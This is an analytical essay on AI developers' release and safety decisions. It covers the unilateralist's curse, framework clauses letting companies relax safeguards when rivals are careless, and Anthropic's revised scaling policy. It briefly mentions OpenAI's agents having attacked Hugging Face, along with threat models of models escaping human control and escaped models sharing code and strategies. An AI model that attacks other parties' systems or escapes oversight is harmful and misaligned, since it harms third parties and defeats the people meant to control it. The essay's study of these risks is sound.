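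Companies disagree about whether such releases are good on balance. In July 2026, dozens of companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter (Microsoft, 2026) compares them with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on Anthropic's website that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but he disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, attackers might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* makes the opposite case for cybersecurity, suggesting that strong open models make the danger easier to assess and that organisations might adapt them to harden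 their own software.

Both sides appeal to the common good, as the model requires, and neither can settle the disagreement by measurement. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that withholding a model requires more confidence in evaluations than existing methods yet provide. There are also no commonly adopted standards for when to release advanced models openly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), so each developer applies its own.

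Opinions differ just as widely about catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as permanent loss of human control. This disagreement matters because the unilateralist's curse is weak when an initiative's harm is much larger than the typical error in estimating it. An AI catastrophe would do enormous harm, but the errors in estimating its probability are also enormous, so a developer could mistake even a terrible gamble for a good one.

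If training a model is itself dangerous, for example because the model could escape, then a developer that starts training also decides for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the unilateralist's curse may apply to superintelligence, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". In the original model, though, everyone is equally cautious, and the one who goes ahead has simply made the largest error. The curse would therefore remain even if every reckless developer left the field. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same name for a different problem, a developer's incentive to race because it distrusts a rival's safety.

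### Where the model fits badly

Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the errors of any two of the five actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one goes ahead at V* = −1 falls from 58% to 41%. If all five make exactly the same error, the chance is 16%, the same as for one actor. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes a majority vote less effective as a remedy, because the voters are more likely to make the same mistake.

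In the model, each actor also decides only once, while real developers reconsider with every new AI system. If five actors reconsider twice, with independent errors each time, the chance of a mistake rises to 93%. Repetition adds less danger if developers keep making the same error, or if they learn from earlier releases.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to selected partners, then through its own servers, and last, if at all, by publishing the weights. A mistake at an early stage is easier to correct. When the US government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic could withdraw the model because it ran on the company's own servers.

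The assumption that everyone aims at the common good fails when actors are self-interested. Suppose each of the five actors expects a private gain worth 0.5 and adds it to its estimate. Each then goes ahead by mistake 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one does so is 84%. Discussion would correct honest errors but not remove the private gain. It is hard to tell whether a company is acting on an honest error or for private gain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they depend on closed models just as Anthropic does, so their positions do not follow simply from their business models. Amodei denied wanting to protect Anthropic from competition.

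Finally, the value of an initiative is assumed to be the same whoever undertakes it, but AI models differ. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Mythos Preview so dangerous in cybersecurity that it gave access only to partners who would use it to secure important software. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which some people considered equally capable, and no cyber catastrophe followed. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI had rated the model High but not Critical for cybersecurity and released it with tighter controls, as its own rule allowed.

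This is weak evidence that the curse was at work, with one cautious developer and one optimistic one, or that Anthropic was too pessimistic. The two companies were deciding about different models, so they could both have been right. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws. That version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

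The value of a release also depends on what other people can already get. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups would take to find a substitute for a withheld model. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. Compared with withholding, immediate release would raise the share of defenders who have the capability a year later by about 50 percentage points, and the share of sophisticated attackers by only 39. But opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other way to get it, would gain nearly the full benefit. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better, and finds that each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions.

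Withholding a dangerous capability may therefore be worthwhile in April but pointless by December, once an equivalent is free to download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on cybersecurity, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai had no published safety framework in July, so the actor that decides for everyone may be one whose precautionary rule outsiders cannot check.

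### Is the curse mostly good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that history favours people who act alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It contends that society already discourages dissent in many ways, from social pressure to prison, and that a principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. The post accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says its dangers are already well understood. In its view, people who want to stop something should argue about its specific harms.

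Bostrom and colleagues largely concede that defiance has often turned out well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working version of their paper, they even admitted that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. They offered two explanations for the good outcomes. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance, or humanity may have been lucky, having in effect made one large bet on science that happened to succeed. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing only the curse could make things worse.

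Many of the historical examples are not really cases of the unilateralist's curse. Tubman, for example, did not have an honest disagreement with slave owners about the common good. One commenter on the post made a similar point about Galileo and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US documents on the Vietnam War. Semmelweis fits the model better, but doctors could have stopped washing their hands if he had been wrong. Another commenter suggested that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because some new technologies have effects that nobody can undo. The historical record is a poor guide to such technologies.

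A stronger objection, also from the 2013 version, is that conformity makes powerful groups more powerful. The example given there is a cartel of mafia bosses, which does less harm if each boss is ready to leave it. A few AI companies that agreed to defer to one another might protect their own position as well as the public, and an employee who wanted to expose a danger would be told to respect the majority. The 2013 version's proposed remedy is to count the views of outsiders too. That would help a whistleblower like Ellsberg, but someone would still have to decide which outsiders to include.

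Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but asks how often the curse matters in practice. Institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the drug will go through years of testing before any patient receives it. Markets benefit from entrepreneurs who are too optimistic, since most of their failures do little harm to other people. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three.

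These objections refute a general duty to conform, but not the arithmetic of the curse. The case for deferring to others is strongest when one actor can do something irreversible to everyone, estimates are poor, and no institution can correct a mistake afterwards. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model meets all three conditions, and training a system that could escape may meet them too. A release through a company's own servers usually does not, because the company or its government can still end it.

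Institutions have improved since Armstrong wrote, but mostly within single countries, so the most permissive country decides for the rest. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that the tests would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part, to be effective.

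## What happens when developers judge their risk against their competitors'?

A developer that releases a dangerous model adds its own risk to the total, and it can also make other developers less careful if they set their safeguards by comparison with the most dangerous model already available. GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 refer in them, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add relative to competitors' models. These six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

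### The clauses

OpenAI has the most detailed clause. Its first framework, from 2023, did not have one, and Fortune (2025) recalls that the company had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. The current clause came with the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers the case in which another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

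- It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Under the same framework, competitors' risk can also affect ordinary decisions about safeguards. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether each dangerous model has sufficient safeguards. It considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other developers' dangerous models and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to these decisions, so a rival's careless release could lower the standard.

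In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it still used the 2025 definition of Critical to assess its new model, Astra. OpenAI also has a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026. There the company undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for what rivals do. But OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

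Google DeepMind compares itself with other developers mainly on security, the measures that stop thieves from copying a model's weights. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept a provision allowing it to adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The newest version as of July 2026 was version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind still holds that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with limited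 external accountability.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, whether a model counts as "critical" depends partly on what rivals' models can do. A model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this excludes catastrophes with more than one sufficient cause, as Anthropic's 2023 definition did. If three companies' models could each help a terrorist make the same pathogen, none of the three would be critical. GovAI could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

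Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond "currently available" tools, including open-weight models, so its baseline changes with every open release. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search. It does not say whether those tools include other companies' models. GovAI's account of these three companies dates from October 2025, and developers often revise their frameworks.

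### The case for relaxing

The case for such clauses is clearest in the earlier example, where one attacker could use any of three models. If A and B have no safeguards, C's safeguards don't stop the attacker.

C's safeguards still take money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it takes to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also reports that stricter security has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. If a rival has made a safeguard useless, dropping it helps these users and frees money for protections that still work.

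The Frontier Model Forum makes a related argument against fixed standards. A developer that holds itself to the risk level of, say, 2023 could be at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to stay at that level without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

GovAI accepts that this reasoning is intuitive, but notes that a reputation for safety also has commercial value, since it attracts customers and staff and prepares a company for future regulation. It also finds this way of judging risk unusual. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Biologists do sometimes reason this way, since one more laboratory working on a common virus adds less risk than a laboratory working on a new one. But those laboratories are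 under strict regulatory oversight, unlike frontier AI developers.

### Three judgments

A company that wants to relax its safeguards on these grounds has to judge whether the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own would leave the total risk about the same. GovAI argues that companies could easily get each of these judgments wrong, and points out that the companies' frameworks do not explain how they would make them.

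Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined definitively whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and research papers, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models.

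Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. A developer may keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and testers can't tell from a model's behavior everything the developer did before release. Two companies can also get equally good results by different methods. GovAI adds that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they probably can't measure anyone else's.

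The effect on total risk depends on what counts as a "meaningful" increase, and OpenAI gives no number. The company would also have to know which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much, before the increase became meaningful. Bias makes these judgments less reliable, because people tend to overrate their own precautions and underrate a competitor's, and a company under commercial pressure wants to conclude that it can relax its safeguards.

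If a company gets each judgment right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. The errors also favour relaxing safeguards, because the company can pick which rival to compare itself with. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome then depends on the most extreme error. Suppose the company has eight rivals, all as careful as itself, and a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one has weaker safeguards. It then has a 57% chance of concluding this about at least one of them.

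### When would the total stay the same?

Even a company that knew everything about its rival's model could misjudge the total risk. Whether relaxing its own precautions adds to that risk depends on the kind of harm.

For misuse, GovAI lists three conditions that must hold for total risk to stay the same when a company drops safeguards that a rival already lacks. Bad actors must know about the rival's unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely. A terrorist may use a famous chatbot because they have never heard of a more dangerous one, or may lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model. Suppose 60 of 100 would-be attackers know about the rival's model and can use it. If the company drops its safeguards, up to 40 more could get help. The first 60 may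 also benefit, because two models with different strengths can be more useful than either alone.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model, so a company that weakens its safeguards to match a careless rival's adds harm of its own. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards causes ten serious mental-health crises a year for every million users, and one with strong safeguards causes one. A company with 50 million users and strong safeguards then weakens them to match a rival with one million users. The rival's users suffer ten crises a year either way, but the number among the larger company's users rises from 50 to 500. OpenAI's clause concerns only far more severe harms, but the same arithmetic applies to AI agents that occasionally break into other people's computers.

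The argument for relaxing is weakest for loss of control, because one company losing control of a system doesn't make it safer for another to build one. If a rival's model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same independent risk nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. GovAI warns that several escaped models could make things worse by exchanging code and strategies. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all three areas its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, where Critical means a model can fully automate AI research.

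The clause also applies when a rival has developed a dangerous model but not released it. Unless someone steals the model, it gives attackers no alternative, so the misuse argument doesn't work. OpenAI would still have to judge that the total risk had not meaningfully increased, and in this case an honest assessment should usually stop it from using the clause.

Companies have a stronger case for comparing their risk with a rival's if the rival has published its model's weights. They can download the model to test its capabilities and safeguards, and they know that nobody can withdraw it. The EU's Code of Practice apparently allows companies to compare their security with that of open models, though GovAI finds it less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards. Guarding weights against theft achieves little if an equally capable model is free to download, but this reasoning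 supports a much narrower clause than OpenAI's.

### One defector, or many small steps

GovAI describes two ways standards could collapse even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly. In one, a race to the bottom, a developer abandons its safeguards and the others quickly lower theirs to stay competitive. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the whole industry. GovAI thinks this is possible unless a government steps in.

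OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival gives only limited protection against this. If safeguards are scored from 0 to 100 and the rival drops from 90 to 20, a company can drop to 21 and still keep the promise.

The promise also works poorly if companies can't see all of each other's safeguards. Suppose two developers start with equally strong safeguards, and each promises to stay 5% more protective than the other. Each can see only 90% of the strength of the other's safeguards, because the rest is secret. The first developer to reconsider lowers its safeguards to 94.5% of the other's true level (0.9 × 1.05) and believes it has kept its promise. Then the other does the same. After ten such moves, the latest to move has only 57% of the protection it started with, even though each move kept the promise as far as the company making it could tell.

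In the other path, the "boiling frog", many companies each accept a small increase in risk and the total rises without anyone noticing. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that wrote these clauses, has itself warned of this "risk creep".

A gradual decline in standards is harder to notice than a sudden collapse, especially without a regulator who tracks total risk, and may be less likely to cause a public backlash. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. They recommend that each company state the maximum risk it will accept, so that outsiders can see when it accepts more.

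### Choosing a baseline

A simple ratchet shows how fast small steps can add up. Suppose each new model may be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest model already available, and every developer uses the full allowance. If the riskiest model today has a risk of 1, the next may have a risk of 1.05, and the one after that 1.05². After twenty releases the accepted level is

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

If the baseline stayed fixed at today's riskiest model, the twentieth release could have a risk of at most 1.05. With the moving baseline, the accepted risk doubles by the fifteenth release. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach the twentieth release in one year.

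This happens because the riskiest model sets the baseline. Releasing a safer model does not lower the baseline, and if the riskiest model has open weights, it can stay available indefinitely. A company could instead compare its model with the average of all existing models, which would rise far more slowly.

European transport regulators use a stricter comparison called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves, but it allows no increase in risk, and if the state of the art becomes safer, every later system must be at least as safe.

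| What each new model may be | Highest risk allowed for the twentieth release |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% riskier than today's riskiest model | 1.05 |
| Up to 5% riskier than the average existing model | 1.19 |
| Up to 5% riskier than the riskiest existing model | 2.65 |
| No riskier than the state of the art (GAMAB) | 1.00 or less |

None of these rules limits total risk by itself. If today's riskiest model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the twenty new models' risks are independent, their combined risk is about 2.1% with the fixed baseline and 3.4% with the ratchet.

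Developers can also fix the baseline at a past date. GovAI cites Alaga and Chen (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum for the option of comparing a new model with the models available in 2023. Rivals cannot move a fixed baseline, but it becomes less informative over time. If free models already give novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, a new model can far exceed a 2021 baseline and yet add nothing to what novices can do today.

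A baseline of today's world without AI solves part of this problem, since it reflects other changes, such as better laboratory equipment, and still counts everything AI contributes. But nobody can observe that world, and it becomes harder to imitate in tests as companies build AI into ordinary tools like search engines.

When a company decides on a single release, it wants to know whether the release will change anything, and comparing its model with a competitor's comes closest to answering that. GovAI says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, which partly explains its appeal. But a long series of such decisions sets no upper limit on total risk.

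OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous in biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, but it may take competitors into account when it decides how strong the safeguards must be. A rival's release can therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but not to change its judgment of whether the model is dangerous. This seems better than Meta's test, under which a rival's model can prevent Meta from classifying its own as critical.

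The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice open. One option it mentions is for developers to commit to being at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and to share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. This would help prevent further decline but would not restore standards that had already slipped.

### Has any company used such a clause?

No company appears to have publicly invoked one. OpenAI had an obvious opportunity with Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. To meet its own standard, the company paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, held back its largest planned training run until August 28, and strengthened Astra's safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI justified the release by pointing to these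 safeguards, and did not argue that a competitor's weaker ones entitled it to do less.

This is modest evidence that companies do not use the exemption as soon as they can. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, which made it a bad time to ask for leniency.

The lack of public cases is also little evidence of how often companies take their rivals into account. OpenAI promises an announcement only if it uses the formal clause. If its Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models in an ordinary decision, outsiders may learn this only from the company's published reasoning, which it may partly redact. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use the comparison to help decide whether a model counts as dangerous at all. If they decide it doesn't, they never have to add the stronger safeguards, so they have no relaxation to announce.

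Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid the formal clause. GovAI suggests that a company may be especially open to liability if it recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor. Such a company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, and anyone suing it could use its public announcement of the change as evidence.

It also might not help the company to show that its rivals were just as careless. GovAI gives the example of a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that he would have become ill anyway from working at the other four. If a court asked whether he would have become ill without each company's conduct, it would have to clear all five. Some legal systems therefore drop this "but-for" test when several parties contribute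 to a harm, and hold each of them liable. GovAI has not done a full legal analysis, but thinks AI companies could be held liable in the same way. Meta's "uniquely enable" rule is also a but-for test.

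## Is the world safer if one developer or state stops alone?

Companies can cite careless rivals as a reason to weaken a safeguard or to avoid pausing. A developer that pauses while others continue removes its own risk from the total, but the developers who remain may be less careful. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 because it had come to think that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

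### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

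The promise always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, traces how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop them. The October 2024 version set a much lower bar, which an ordinary competitor could meet. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press the US government to regulate.

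Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of February 24, 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

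Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, and the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models come out before such trials end. Governments moved slowly. The security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible", according to a report by the research institute RAND, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

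These difficulties don't by themselves support the new policy. Under the old one, being unable to build a safeguard was a reason for Anthropic to stop. It becomes a reason to continue only if stopping would make other developers more dangerous or deprive the world of some other benefit that outweighs the risk.

### Honest correction or broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the change, but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but defends going ahead will get less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even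 when it wasn't. They preferred an open change, with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Three had weakened or dropped theirs by July, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it partly by arguing that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". He says he always expected a new kind of risk policy to change fundamentally, and that he valued such commitments mainly as a route to regulation rather than as a way to get companies to pause voluntarily. He had recommended escape clauses in his earlier proposal for if-then commitments. He also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold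 had been crossed.

Critics answer that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding. One critic recalls hearing this more than a dozen times, and another says people chose careers because of it. They argue that a commitment is not a promise if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

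The policy did contain an exception, so Karnofsky has a point about what it said. The loss of trust still does harm, including to Anthropic's own strategy. The company now relies on conditional commitments, which are promises to take a precaution if specified others take it too. Rivals have less reason to respond to such a promise if they expect Anthropic to revise it.

### What Anthropic will do alone

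The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations differ most for the most capable systems.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or improve them | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
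| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend similar protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Automate AI research or greatly accelerate it | Research better security, log all critical AI development, test models' behaviour and publish reviewed risk reports | Show that neither state-backed attackers, nor the company's own insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

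Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons by itself, but says it cannot alone guarantee the safety level of AI advanced enough to automate research. The difference between the two columns is therefore the precaution Anthropic considers necessary but will not promise to take unless others do. Some of that precaution would also be less burdensome if developers followed the same credible safety rules, because they would not have to treat each other as likely thieves.

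Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which competitors' conduct changes what Anthropic must do. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
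| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

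None of these requires a delay in a close race where even one rival has poor safeguards, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. The promise to match careful competitors does not apply if there is even one holdout. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of proving its safety convincingly, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Since April 2026, the policy has explicitly stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) describes this clarification as leaving the substance unchanged.

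The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to continue quietly. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high, and justifies continuing partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

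The trust may be a weak check. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The policy also sets no limit on how much risk the board and the trust may approve.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

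On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its policy allows two ways of meeting it. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Twice the pace means two years' progress in one, so if AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

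Anthropic based the decision on expected acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as citing "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that found, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

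In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's public report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

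Meeting the threshold brings into force Anthropic's own plans for automated research, but it did not trigger a halt. Some of the plans were already under way, and Anthropic had reported in April that it had launched the planned security projects. A highly capable model also requires an outside review if Anthropic redacts important parts of its risk report, and it makes the two promises to delay in Appendix A relevant. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in its newsroom. The company does not appear to have said publicly which of the three situations applies, if any.

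Later comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggest that the company isn't far enough ahead to be obliged to delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Yet that remark came in an essay announcing that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress fell short. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) points out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, so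 the wait Anthropic will adopt on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

### How much would rivals' risk have to rise?

Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a more careful fifth has a 0.5% chance. The total risk is

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.995 ≈ 4.4%

If the fifth developer leaves and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3.9%. Its departure makes the world less safe only if the risk p at each of the other four rises so far that

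1 − (1 − p)⁴ > 4.4%

If the fifth developer stops, total risk rises once p, the risk from each remaining developer, exceeds about 1.12%, which is only about an eighth higher than if the fifth had stayed. Equivalently, the fifth developer is right to stay if its presence lowers each rival's risk by at least a ninth.

| Risk of the developer that leaves | Total before it leaves | Total if the others stay at 1% | Others' risk at which leaving has no benefit |
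|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 1.02% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 1.12% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1.25% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 1.50% |

The safest developer has the weakest case for leaving, because its departure removes the least risk, which a small increase in the others' risk outweighs. The argument for staying therefore appeals to any company that considers itself careful. Suppose five developers each pose a risk of 1%, but each believes that its own risk is 0.1% and that its departure would raise the risk from each of the others to 1.1%. All five then stay, and the total risk remains 4.9%. Outsiders need evidence of a developer's absolute risk before they can judge whether its argument for staying is sound.

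A developer that stops alone reduces total risk less when its risks overlap with those of other developers. If one attacker could use any of the five models, the careful developer removes no risk by stopping, so even a tiny increase in risk elsewhere raises the total. The developer has a much better reason to stop if the risk comes from independent accidents, such as a model escaping from the company's own servers.

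### What would happen to customers, chips and research?

The 12% increase could happen simply because rivals took over some of the careful developer's work. If the five companies are the same size and risk grows in proportion to activity, moving half of the careful developer's activity to the other four would make each of them grow by an eighth, and each one's risk would rise to 1.125%. More than half would probably move if a company closed its service, since most customers would rather switch to another AI than do without. But a company that stopped training and kept selling its existing models would lose customers more slowly.

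Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic gave these up, rivals could use the chips, but they would not gain that capacity if Anthropic kept it for safety research.

A long stop would hurt safety research, because a company that no longer trains frontier models can't study the newest ones unless others give it access. Methods it has already published would stay available. Anthropic reports that some companies have adopted filters against bioweapons requests similar to its own, and these would presumably remain if Anthropic paused.

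Influence is harder to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. He calls such effects a "Race to the Top" and says they are strongest if Anthropic leads the industry, but work to some extent even when it doesn't. This suggests that a slower Anthropic would keep some of its influence.

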